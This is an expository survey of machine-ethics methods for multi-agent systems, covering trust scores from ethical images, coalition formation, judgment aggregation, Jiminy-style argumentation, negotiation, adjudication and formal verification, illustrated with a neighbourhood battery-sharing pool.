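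Fully informed judgment only tests whether an agent follows its own ethics. A battery agent whose one rule is to serve its own household would pass by keeping its unit every evening. When choosing partners, a judge should usually adopt the other agent's view of the situation but apply its own rules. The judge also needs a way to check that view, since a free-rider could pretend to believe the pool was broken.

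The demonstration program is too crude for choosing partners. It classes an agent as ethical if at least one of its recorded actions matches what the judge would have done, and otherwise as unethical. Little John could rob nine people, give to Paul once and be classed as ethical, but he would be classed as unethical if he did nothing but wait.

### From verdicts to trust

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Building ethical collectives*, replace this one-off verdict with an ethical image, a running assessment of how far an agent's behaviour conforms to the judge's ethics:

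image = total weight of conforming actions / total weight of all judged actions

The result lies between 0 and 1. The judge converts it into a label, such as improper, neutral or congruent, using thresholds that the designer sets. In one example, an agent with a result of 0.75 or higher is labelled congruent. If the label is good enough, a trust function then produces a belief that the other agent is trustworthy. The judge can require that belief before delegating a task, sharing data or admitting the agent to a pool.

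An agent has only one ethical image of each neighbour, but it can form several moral images of that neighbour, each covering a subset of the agent's moral rules. It might trust a neighbour to report its battery level honestly but not to contribute.

Suppose a battery agent conforms on seven of ten evenings, including the last five. With equal weights its image is 7/10, or 0.70, which is below the 0.75 threshold. If the last five evenings count double, the total weight is 5 + 10 = 15 and the conforming weight is 2 + 10 = 12. The image rises to 0.80 and the agent passes. An agent with the opposite history would do worse:

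| Record over ten evenings | Equal weights | Last five count double |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the first five, then all five | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All of the first five, then two of five | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The choice of weights is therefore a moral one. Boissier and colleagues describe weighting recent actions heavily as a form of forgiveness. If every evening counted equally, an agent that conformed on only two of its first ten evenings would need 22 perfect evenings in a row to reach 0.75. A designer could also weight actions by their consequences, so that cutting off somebody's medical device counted for more than missing an ordinary contribution.

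Setting the threshold is also a moral choice. After one evening, an agent's image can only be 0 or 1, so a newcomer with a blown fuse would start with the worst possible image. A tolerant judge sets a low threshold until it has enough observations. Judging and trusting are actions, so an agent can have moral rules about them. Boissier and colleagues give the example of a rule that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) suggests that such an "ethics of trust" could also include leniency, intransigence and loyalty.

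The judge's standard for conforming behaviour also matters. Biologists and economists study a similar problem called indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation. The simplest scoring rule raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers it when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that this rule cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help by mistake. One weakness is that refusing to help a known cheat lowers an agent's own score. An ethical image can avoid this if the judge's ethics permits the refusal, as a conditional duty to help does.

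Agents that judge privately may also reach different conclusions. Suppose one neighbour knows that a household's fuse blew and another thinks the household cheated. The second may then think less of the first for continuing to share with that household. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains how such disagreements can multiply, because each one changes how an observer interprets later actions. Graded scores may help. In the model in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, individuals keep private running scores of one another, and cooperation can remain stable even when their information is noisy. This supports using a running score rather than a single verdict, though the agents in the model follow simple norms and have no ethical reasoner.

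### What contributors gain by choosing partners

Excluding a free-rider raises each of the three contributors' payoffs from 1.2 to 1.6, provided the multiplier stays at 1.6. The street's total payoff remains 5.8, because the free-rider loses the 1.2 units that the contributors gain between them. The total rises to 6.4 only if the threat of exclusion persuades the fourth agent to contribute.

The example also leaves out a possible drawback of strictness. With a fixed multiplier, the three contributors never lose by excluding the fourth agent, even if it contributes almost every evening. In practice, a smaller pool might be less efficient. Suppose the multiplier falls to 1.4 when there are only three members. If the fourth agent contributes on a fraction *p* of evenings, each of the others averages 1.2 + 0.4*p* with it in the pool and 1.4 without it, so they do better to keep it when *p* is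 above 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 would exclude some agents that are worth keeping.

Partner choice can produce cooperation without any ethics. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish agents learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that could choose their partners learned tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, while agents paired at random learned always to defect. An ethical reasoner is therefore not needed to punish free-riders, but it is more useful when the same action could be a breach or a legitimate exception.

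Language-model agents have made less use of reputation. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation among them in social dilemmas, and reputation worked significantly less well than repeated play. Giving the models more detail about a partner's past, which would help an ethical judge, slightly reduced cooperation. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. When reputations were available, 58% of the models' justifications mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. A designer therefore can't assume that a model shown its neighbours' ethical images will use them sensibly.

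### The asset-market demonstration

ETHICAA tested its judging agents in a simulated stock market built on JaCaMo. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier began with agents that judged only their own trades. The market had two ethical agents, eight speculators without ethics and ten random traders for each asset. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

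The speculators bought an asset when its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its average over the last 40, and sold it otherwise. They reversed this rule when the price moved unusually far from its recent average. The ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades they desired, then applied environmental rules. Under these rules, trading shares in Legrand, an electrical equipment maker with an environmental label, was moral. Trading shares in the French energy company EDF was both moral and immoral, because its nuclear plants help fight climate change but don't promote renewable energy.

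The ethical agents had three principles, in order of preference:

1. A trade is right if it is possible, desired, moral and not immoral.
2. A trade is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral.
3. A trade is right if it is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesired.

Cointe and colleagues published the portfolio of one ethical agent. The agent traded Legrand shares most, and traded other shares when no moral trade was available. Its EDF holding never changed because no principle allowed an immoral trade. The agent followed its rules, but the rules were badly chosen, because an investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell EDF shares.

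In the later version, the agents also judged one another. Whenever a trade went through, each ethical agent received a message and updated its images of the buyer and seller. All actions had equal weight. An image below 0.4 was improper, one from 0.4 up to 0.6 was neutral, and anything higher was congruent. There were three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, as well as random traders.

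Boissier and colleagues tracked one judge's images of the other agents over time. The images of agents that shared the judge's ethics stayed at similar values, and most of the rest slowly settled at values that reflected the agents' behaviour. Some random traders, which had no ethics, kept an image of exactly 0 or a perfect 1 because they could trade only an asset that the judge always condemned or always approved.

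The demonstration shows that agents can compute ethical images from observed trades, but not that the images help anyone. The researchers didn't measure whether joint payoff increased, and the published results don't compare profits with and without trust or show whether trusted agents were treated better. After the earlier experiment, Cointe and colleagues said they could not yet evaluate the financial cost of ethical behaviour.

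### Forming teams when agents disagree about stability

An agent can use trust to accept or reject partners one at a time. Dividing a population into teams is harder, because each agent's choice affects which teams are open to the others. Game theorists model this as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks all the teams it could belong to, including a team of one. A solution concept is a test of whether a division into teams is stable.

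Most models use the same test for every agent to decide whether a division of agents into teams is stable. In *Hedonic coalition games with multiple solution concepts*, Vallée and Bonnet let each agent have its own test, since agents may differ in how much they consider others before changing teams. A division is consensually stable if it passes every agent's test.

Boissier and colleagues work through an example with three agents, here called A, B and C:

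| Agent | Ranking of teams, best first | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | AB, A alone, ABC, AC | Nash stability: no existing team, and not being alone, would suit me better |
| B | BC, ABC, AB, B alone | Individual rationality: I am at least as well off as alone |
| C | BC, ABC, C alone, AC | Pareto optimality: no other division would suit me better without making someone worse off |

There are five possible divisions. A rejects the team of all three and the pairing AC, because it would rather be alone. It also rejects everyone being alone, because it could then join B. That leaves two divisions:

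- **A alone, with B and C together.** B and C have their favourite team. A would prefer to be with B, but could only join both of them, which it likes less than being alone.
- **A and B together, with C alone.** A has its favourite team and B is better off than alone. C would like to join B, with or without A, but either change would make A worse off.

If all three agents used Nash stability, the second division would fail because B would leave A for C. It is acceptable only because B's test is undemanding and C considers A's preferences. Letting agents use different tests can therefore make more divisions acceptable, but agents with less demanding tests may end up with worse teams.

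Finding a stable division can be difficult. A program can quickly check whether a given division satisfies one agent under every test that Boissier and colleagues consider except Pareto optimality. That check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether any consensually stable division exists is NP-complete if no agent uses Pareto optimality. If any agent does, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ and can be harder still, because the program may have to search through the divisions and compare each candidate with all the others.

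They also generated 1,000 random games for each group size from three to seven agents. The table gives the mean number of divisions per game that passed each test.

| Agents | Possible divisions | Nash stable | Consensually stable | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.22 | 1.55 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.16 | 2.19 | 18.35 |
| 6 | 203 | 0.10 | 3.14 | 54.13 |
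| 7 | 877 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 171.90 |

About 80% of the three-agent games had at least one consensually stable division, but only about 40% of the seven-agent games did. The mean number of such divisions still rose because some of the larger games had many.

To handle games without a solution, Vallée and Bonnet let agents rank the tests as well as the teams. An agent makes a concession when it has to accept a test lower on its list. The procedure picks the division into teams that is best for whoever concedes most, then for whoever concedes next most, and so on. In 10,000 five-agent games with random preferences, about 60% needed no concessions, and in about 98% at most two agents had to accept their second choice. These results are encouraging, but real households might all want the same partner or all refuse the same one, which could make agreement much harder.

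### Liberty, altruism and hedonism

Boissier and colleagues then use such tests to represent moral values. They describe each value by the changes of team that an agent guided by it would want to make. A division of agents into teams is stable when no agent wants another change.

- **Liberty:** The agent wants any change that makes nobody worse off in the team it joins or the team it leaves.
- **Altruism:** The agent wants to move by itself if this benefits at least one other agent and harms no other. In a variant called altruistic suicide, the agent does not gain from the move.
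- **Hedonism:** The agent wants a change that benefits everyone in the new team, itself included, and everyone left behind. This follows a maxim by the French writer Nicolas Chamfort about enjoying oneself and giving enjoyment without doing harm.

A stable division always exists if all agents follow hedonism, but it may not if they all follow liberty or altruism. Suppose agent A wants to team up with agent B, but B prefers to be alone. If both are altruists and start apart, B joins A to please it. Once they are together, A leaves to please B, and the cycle starts again.

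These definitions capture only part of what the words usually mean. Liberty is normally a permission to move, but here it means that the agent wants to make every harmless move, even one that doesn't benefit the agent. *Building ethical collectives* presents the definitions as minimal versions that designers can add to. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) covers a different approach, in which altruists consider their friends' satisfaction with a team when they rank it.

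The battery pool has a more practical problem. Contributors make a free-rider worse off when they leave it behind, which is harm under all three values. Agents that follow these values would therefore never leave, and the free-rider could exploit them indefinitely. A designer could fix this by having agents ignore harm to those with a bad ethical image. Boissier and colleagues developed images and value-based teams separately, and say the next step is to combine them.

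### Hidden motives and feigned virtue

An ethical image records what an agent did, but not why. Boissier and colleagues say their model does not try to infer other agents' intentions. A battery agent that contributes out of duty therefore looks the same as one that contributes to avoid a fine. The difference doesn't matter for tonight's pool, since both contributions are worth the same, but it matters when conditions change, for example if the fine is abolished. An agent's behaviour is most informative about its motives on evenings when it could gain by cheating without being caught, but its neighbours are least likely to observe it then.

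Agents can take advantage of this. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models a competition between honest strategies, which cooperate in public and in private, and hypocritical ones, which cooperate in public but try to get away with defecting in private. A hypocritical battery agent would contribute whenever the meter worked and keep its unit whenever the meter failed, so its image would be a perfect 1.

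Random audits are one way to deter the hypocrite, which gains 0.6 each time it cheats. If audits catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 6 units to make cheating unprofitable. Exclusion lowers a household's payoff from 1.6 to 1.0 per evening, so it would have to last more than ten evenings.

An agent can also exploit the threshold without hiding anything. If it contributes on three evenings out of four, its image with equal weights settles at 0.75 and it remains trusted. It averages 1.75 units per evening, compared with 1.6 if it always contributed, while each honest neighbour averages 1.5. A fine for each missed evening would work better here, because a threshold lets the agent miss some evenings without penalty.

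### When like-minded agents shut out the rest

An agent that trusts only those who conform to its own ethics will tend to choose partners that resemble it. In the asset market, a judge could form a low image of an agent for holding a different theory of the good, even if the agent followed that theory scrupulously. For example, a judge that cares only about renewable energy may apply the label "improper" both to a cheat and to an honest investor who buys nuclear shares to fight climate change. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines a related bias in language-model agents, with attention to stakes, observed norms and reputation.

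Judges can also exclude the agents with the best reasons for not contributing. Suppose the medical device needs extra power on three evenings out of ten, and the household contributes on the other seven. A judge that doesn't know about the device gives the household an image of 0.70 and excludes it, while a judge that knows gives it 1.0.

If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the three neighbours gain from the mistake, since their averages each rise from 1.48 to 1.6. The excluded household's average drops from 1.78 to 1.0, and the street as a whole loses 0.42 units per evening. The household also loses the pooled power on evenings when the device needs more than one unit. The neighbours therefore have no selfish reason to look for a better explanation of the household's behaviour.

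A pool can reduce this risk by judging members only on the rules that matter to it. It needs a moral image of whether they contribute fairly, not an ethical image of everything they do. It can also accept a certificate that a household has a valid exemption, without asking what the exemption is for. Excluded agents also need a way to rejoin. An agent outside the pool has no more evenings on which to conform, so its image cannot improve, however forgiving the weights are. A trial period after a fixed time would give it a chance to improve its image.

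## Reaching one decision when the reasoners disagree

The members of the battery pool may disagree about whether a household deserves an exemption or a second chance, but the pool has to settle on one answer. Suppose the household with the medical device asks its three neighbours for an extra unit of power tonight. Their reasoners could disagree about three things:

- **Facts.** One neighbour believes the device has a full backup battery, so the household isn't in need.
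- **Moral rules.** Another accepts that the household is in need but has no rule that need creates a duty to share.
- **Ranking of principles.** Two neighbours agree that helping is moral and that running down their own family's reserve is immoral. One gives priority to doing what a moral rule supports, so it shares. The other gives priority to avoiding what a moral rule forbids, so it refuses.

An agent can find the source of a disagreement by judging again with one component borrowed from the other agent, as Robin Hood did when he judged Little John using Little John's beliefs. If borrowing the beliefs produces agreement, the dispute is about facts.

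When neighbours disagree about a fact and a reading from the device can settle it, checking is better than voting. If they have different moral rules, they can argue about exceptions or negotiate a common rule. If they rank their principles differently, more evidence won't help, and they need a ranking agreed in advance or a way to give each ranking some weight.

Some disputes are about how rules apply to the facts. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a moral dilemma, where obligations conflict, from a "normative conflict", where stakeholders disagree about what a situation counts as. Two neighbours might read the same meter and still disagree about whether the household counts as "in need", and a shared definition would settle this better than another sensor would.

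### Why a vote on the conclusion is not enough

Suppose the three neighbours vote on two premises and a conclusion:

| | The household is in need | If it is in need, we must share | We must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Neighbour 2 | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each neighbour is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them, which is called a discursive dilemma. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) traces the modern discussion to legal scholars who noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that a contract existed, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, while only one finds the defendant liable.

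A vote on the conclusion alone goes two to one against sharing, but it doesn't record that neighbour 3 objects only to a factual claim. If the device sends a reading that proves its backup battery is empty, neighbour 3 will change sides and the pool will share. A pool that recorded only the refusal would have no basis for requesting that reading. It also couldn't explain the refusal to the household, because no single reason has majority support.

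### The impossibility theorem

Replacing majority voting with some other rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered groups of two or more that judge several connected statements, such as *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", along with their negations. "If *p*, then *q*" works as well as "*p* and *q*", so the theorem covers the neighbours' vote. They proved that no procedure meets all four of these conditions:

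- **Universal domain:** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** The group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
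- **Collective rationality:** The group's judgments are also complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. Complete means that the group accepts either each statement or its negation.

The neighbours' vote shows why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the group accepts a statement. Three statements have two supporters each: "the household is in need", "if it is in need, we must share" and "we don't have to share". If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group has to accept the three negations. But "if it is in need, we must share" is false only when the household is in need and the neighbours don't have to share. The other two negations deny both, so the group contradicts itself again.

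### Ways out

Every way out gives up at least one condition. Three procedures are common:

- **Premise-based:** The group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion. The neighbours share.
- **Conclusion-based:** The group votes only on the conclusion and takes no position on the premises. The neighbours refuse.
- **Distance-based:** The group adopts the consistent set of judgments that differs least from its members' votes, counting each disagreement with each member as 1. Here, the judgments of neighbours 1, 2 and 3 each have a total distance of 4, and the only other consistent set has a distance of 5. The procedure therefore needs a tie-breaker. A fourth voter who agreed with neighbour 3 would tip the result to neighbour 3's judgments.

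The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats premises and conclusions differently. It can therefore produce a decision that nobody supports. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so the premise-based procedure approves the sacrifice.

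The group also has to decide which statements are the premises. Suppose the neighbours choose the second and third columns of the table. They accept that need would create a duty but reject the duty, so they have to conclude that the household is not in need. They would then have decided a medical question by voting on obligations. For an ethical reasoner, it makes more sense to settle the facts first, then the rules, and derive the action from both.

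Another option is to leave some questions open. If a group judges *k* statements and accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, its judgments are always consistent. With three statements, each needs more than two-thirds support, so three members out of four would be enough, but a group of three neighbours would have to be unanimous. Tonight's votes would then decide nothing, and the household would be left waiting.

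Discussion sometimes removes the problem. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each statement, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The majority then always agrees with the middle member. The group could instead let one member decide, which gives up anonymity. List reports that dictatorship is the only kind of procedure that meets the other conditions once anonymity is dropped.

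Premise-based voting also rewards lying. Neighbour 2 opposes sharing, but its honest vote that the household is in need helps sharing win. If it falsely denies the need, that premise loses two to one and the pool refuses to share. Neighbour 3 can get the same result by voting against a rule it accepts. A yes-or-no majority vote on the conclusion gives neither of them a reason to lie. The pool can reduce the incentive to lie by taking factual premises from a meter or a medical certificate.

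### Jiminy and the smart home

Formal argumentation examines how the reasoners' reasons bear on one another instead of counting votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) uses it to combine the ethics of several stakeholders inside one machine. Each stakeholder has an avatar, an idea later reused in the taxi experiment.

Their example is a smart home that monitors its own air quality. It detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. They supply eight norms, each tagged with the values it promotes, and the child adds a claim about medical use. From these and its own observations, the house builds five arguments:

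- **A (parents):** Smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents. Once they know, it should not alert the police. The values are health, responsibility and autonomy.
- **B (law):** A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the house should alert the police. The values are health and legality.
- **C (manufacturer):** The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it. The values are good to consumers and privacy.
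- **D (child):** If the smoking is for a medical purpose, nobody can infer that it is illegal.
- **E (the house's observations):** The smoking is recreational.

Arguments attack one another in three ways. A and C each rebut B, and B rebuts them, because their conclusions conflict with B's. D undercuts B by blocking the inference from smoking to illegality. E undermines D by denying its assumption of a medical purpose.

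The house then looks for sets of arguments that it can accept together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and the set must counter every outside attack on its members. A preferred extension is a set that can't grow without breaking these conditions. Nothing attacks E, so E is in every preferred extension and D is in none. B can defend itself against A and C, and they can defend themselves against B. This leaves two preferred extensions: {B, E}, which alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, which alerts only the parents.

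If the smoking had been medical, E would disappear and nothing would attack D. B would then fail, and {A, C, D} would be the only preferred extension. That fact would settle the dispute without the house having to rank any values.

With recreational smoking, the house needs a ranking. Liao and colleagues assume the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health, from most to least important. They use two rules to compare the values behind the two extensions:

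- **Democratic:** Set X is at least as good as set Y if, for every value in Y, X contains a value at least as important.
- **Elitist:** Set X is at least as good as set Y if Y contains some value that is no more important than any value in X.

Under the democratic rule, {B, E} wins because it includes legality and the other extension includes no value as important. Under the elitist rule, the two extensions tie because both include health, the least important value.

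Under the democratic rule, legality alone beats any number of values ranked below it. Despite its name, the rule doesn't count votes or values. Under the elitist rule, promoting health as well as legality strangely weakens the legal norm's case for calling the police. If the norm promoted only legality, {B, E} would win outright.

Stakeholders could exploit the tags. If the family tagged one of its norms with legality, the democratic rule would also produce a tie. Liao and colleagues point out that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. They leave open who should set the order of values, though they suggest users could choose it for systems that can't do serious harm.

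### What the later Jiminy changed

The 2023 version drops the fixed order of values because stakeholders may not agree on one. It also distinguishes between obligations, permissions and norms that define what counts as what. A permission overrides a conflicting obligation, so stakeholders can use permissions to write exceptions.

Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict. If they do, it goes through up to three stages and can stop as soon as the conflict disappears:

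1. **Combine the arguments.** Jiminy puts all the stakeholders' arguments in one network and works out which attacks succeed.
2. **Combine the norms.** It builds new arguments that use norms from different stakeholders.
3. **Apply priority norms.** It uses rules of its own about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation at hand.

The main example is a smart speaker that has recorded evidence of a serious threat to society. One of the user's norms protects privacy, and another requires the speaker to report dangers. The manufacturer's norms require collecting data without permission when there is a threat. Legal norms require the manufacturer to obey the law and, if it does business in Norway, to follow the European data protection regulation.

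| Stage | Recommendations still possible |
|---|---|
| 1. Combined arguments | Collect data without permission and report the threat; *or* protect privacy |
| 2. Combined norms | Obey the law, follow the regulation and report the threat; *or* collect data without permission and report the threat; *or* follow the regulation and protect privacy |
| 3. Priority norms | Obey the law, follow the regulation and report the threat |

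The second stage makes the conflict worse here. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, registration in Norway counts as doing business there. Combined with the legal norm about such businesses, this creates a duty to follow the regulation, a duty that neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. In a variant where the law instead permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the same stage resolves the conflict, and the speaker obeys the law and reports the threat.

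In the third stage, the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and over the user because the speaker has found a threat. Oddly, the speaker follows a data protection regulation while giving up its users' privacy. This happens because, in their example, Liao and colleagues listed protecting privacy as incompatible with obeying the law. Argumentation resolves only the conflicts that somebody has described, and it doesn't check whether the descriptions are sensible.

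Jiminy settles what a situation counts as before it applies priorities, so stakeholders can't gain priority just by classifying the situation in their own favor. Suppose a power company has priority over households in an emergency, and one of its norms classes any shortage as an emergency. If a household disputes this under its own norms, the company can't use its emergency priority to win that dispute.

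Even the third stage can end with several recommendations or none. Jiminy can then leave the agent free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of non-conflicting extensions. The process can also take too long, because the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. For a driverless car, Liao and colleagues suggest running the stages in order until a deadline and using the best recommendation so far. For sensitive decisions, stakeholders might prefer to stop at the earliest stage that resolves the disagreement, so that Jiminy favours one of them only when it has to.

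### Negotiating a common ethics

Jiminy needs stakeholders who already have norms. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, suggest that agents could negotiate their norms instead. Agents would play a tournament of games, such as 100 rounds of one social dilemma followed by 100 rounds of another. Each agent could recognise the others from one game to the next and simulate the consequences of its actions. Between games, an agent could propose a rule for a given context, which the others would accept or reject. Agents would keep to the rules they had accepted, and rules that didn't benefit them would disappear. The society's ethics would be the code that most agents still followed at the end.

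This is a remedy for disagreement about moral rules, and it lets the rules change with circumstances. But Nallur and Collier present a design without results, and they acknowledge that negotiating strength would affect the outcome.

The battery pool shows how much that could matter. Suppose the households negotiate how to divide the 6.4 units they get when all four contribute, and they split the gains from an agreement equally. If each would have 1.0 without a deal, each gets 1.6. Now suppose the household with the medical device would have to spend 0.6 units on a backup service without the pool, leaving it with 0.4. The gain from an agreement rises from 2.4 to 3.0, or 0.75 per household. The household with the device then gets 1.15, while each neighbour gets 1.75. Its need for the pool reduces its share because it would have less without a deal.

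Agents might also agree on a code that suits them but that people find unacceptable. Nallur and Collier suggest restricting the language agents use for proposals so that they can't express certain rules. This helps only with rules the designers thought to exclude.

### Adjudicating between conflicting reports

When the dispute is mainly about facts, the group can appoint an agent to weigh the evidence. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, describe an adjudicator that receives conflicting reports over time. It assigns each claim one of four strengths:

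1. At least one other agent believes it.
2. Believing it is more reasonable than suspending judgment.
3. Believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
4. Every agent believes it.

In the scenario, a military squad is deciding whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. The adjudicator must determine whether the strike would violate the doctrine of double effect, which here requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm by a set margin.

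| New report | Strength of the belief that the strike fails |
|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person both inside and not inside | 2 |
| Radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| The repaired drone sees two civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the strike is not permissible. It handles the faulty drone's contradictory report by treating the drone as having suspended judgment.

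The final verdict is less secure than its strength suggests. The high-altitude drone and the repaired drone both support the conclusion that the strike fails the test, but one found the building empty and the other found civilians in it. The verdict's strength depends on how many agents share a belief, so the adjudicator counts the two drones together, as two against one. If it discarded the first report, which two later ones contradict, the count would be one against one. With an even split, refusing to bomb the building would still be right, but because of the harm a mistake would do rather than the count.

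Bringsjord and colleagues argue that impossibility theorems don't apply to their design because its agents supply arguments, not just preferences or verdicts. They compare the adjudicator to a "philosopher king". In List and Pettit's terms, such an adjudicator does not satisfy systematicity, because its verdict on one claim can depend on the arguments for others. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented only part of the reasoning and assumed that the agents had already translated what they saw into logical formulas. In practice, that translation could introduce many of the errors.

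### Weights and moral parliaments

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which is how a single person should act when unsure which ethical theory is right. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the person's confidence in that theory and adds the results. This works badly when one theory uses much larger numbers than the others. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in a theory that rates sharing 1 point better than refusing, and 1% confident in one that rates it 1,000 points worse. The weighted total for sharing is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent refuses because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly wrong.

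Limiting every theory to the same range of scores solves this. If scores run from −1 to 1, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the agent shares. But the limit also hides real differences in stakes, so a failed medical device could count no more than a cold living room.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Suppose a health theory has 30 delegates, and an efficiency theory and an equality theory have 35 each. If all delegates voted only for their own theory's first choice, the health delegates would never win. But they might care about little besides the device. They could then support the efficiency delegates on how to divide surplus power in return for votes to protect the device, and the two groups' 65 votes would be enough to decide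 both questions.

A pool could use a parliament with delegates from each household. It would still have to specify how the delegates bargain, because different bargaining rules can lead to different decisions. The decision may also be hard to justify to a household that lost out in a trade on an unrelated issue.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares how the methods handle four common problems. An extreme weight is a claim so strong that it overrides all other considerations.

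| Method | Misreporting | Extreme weights | Minorities | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based vote | Members can lie about a premise to change the conclusion | One member has one vote | Can lose every time | Ties need a casting vote |
| Argumentation (Jiminy) | Others can inspect the norms, but stakeholders can word them to their advantage | A top-ranked value or stakeholder can override all others | One undefeated argument can beat many | May leave several recommendations |
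| Negotiation | Agents can bluff about walking away | An agent that refuses to compromise gains power | Agents with poor alternatives get less | No deal, so nothing changes |
| Adjudication | Others can check the reasoning, but not always the evidence | An insistent agent gains no extra strength | A lone accurate report can lose to several mistaken ones | Weak belief; the designer must decide if it is enough to act on |
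| Weighted scores | Members can exaggerate their scores | One theory can dominate unless scores have a limit | Count in proportion to weight and stakes | Exact ties are rare |
| Moral parliament | Delegates can exaggerate what they are giving up | Seats limit a theory's influence | Can trade votes on other issues | Needs a final vote or lottery |

None of the methods is safe from misreporting when agents supply their own facts. An agent can also change the facts instead of lying about them, as the simulated taxi did when it idled until evening. Alcaraz calls such gaming of norms "norm avoidance". A battery could run down its reserve every afternoon and truthfully report in the evening that it is in need. To prevent this, the pool's rule would have to depend on how the need arose.

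### Choosing a procedure

A designer can choose among these methods by asking the following questions in order:

1. **Can somebody check the facts in time?** If so, check them before anyone votes or argues. If the reports conflict and nobody can check them directly, use an adjudicator that records the reasons behind each report as well as its conclusion.
2. **How long does the group have?** If it has only seconds, it should apply priority rules written in advance, with a safe default if they don't settle the matter. Jiminy's early stages may also fit, but negotiation and parliaments are better for setting standing rules than for deciding individual cases.
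3. **How bad would a mistake be?** If one option could cause serious and irreversible harm, require near-unanimity for that option, and don't let many small benefits outweigh the harm. For low stakes, a simple majority on the conclusion is quick and gives members little reason to lie.
4. **Who will need an explanation?** If the group has to justify its decision to the people affected, it should use argumentation or a premise-based vote, because both produce reasons that people can challenge. A weighted total is harder to dispute, and a bargain may reflect only who could afford to hold out.

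The four households could negotiate their standing rules once a year, with a guaranteed minimum of power for the medical device that nobody can bargain away. On an ordinary evening, they would establish the facts from the meters and a medical certificate, then apply the written rules. If a new kind of case came up, they could vote on the premises of the argument. If they were still undecided at nightfall, the device would get its power and they could discuss compensation in the morning.

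## Checking the system and recognising its failures

The households can rely on a default such as "when in doubt, power the device" only if their agents follow it. Someone could watch the agents for a month and miss the one combination of events in which they don't. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a program, or a model of it, has a precisely stated property in every case the model covers.

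Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, separate two kinds of property. The first is that the reasoner correctly implements its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least bad option under that theory. The second is that the designer picked the right rules, which they check by deciding on the correct action in a particular scenario and testing whether the reasoner selects it. A battery agent whose only rule is "never share" could satisfy the first property and fail the second.

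### Proving that an agent follows a stated ethical rule

A theorem prover tries to derive the property from a formal description of the agent. Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, developed a method of this kind for ETHICAA. They treat a moral rule as a limit on the values a variable may take in some context, and an ethical rule as an order of priority among moral rules. When two moral rules conflict, no agent can obey both, so there is nothing to prove. The method therefore converts the rules and their order into conditions that an agent can meet:

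1. When the higher-priority rule applies, the agent obeys it.
2. When only the lower-priority rule applies, the agent obeys that one.
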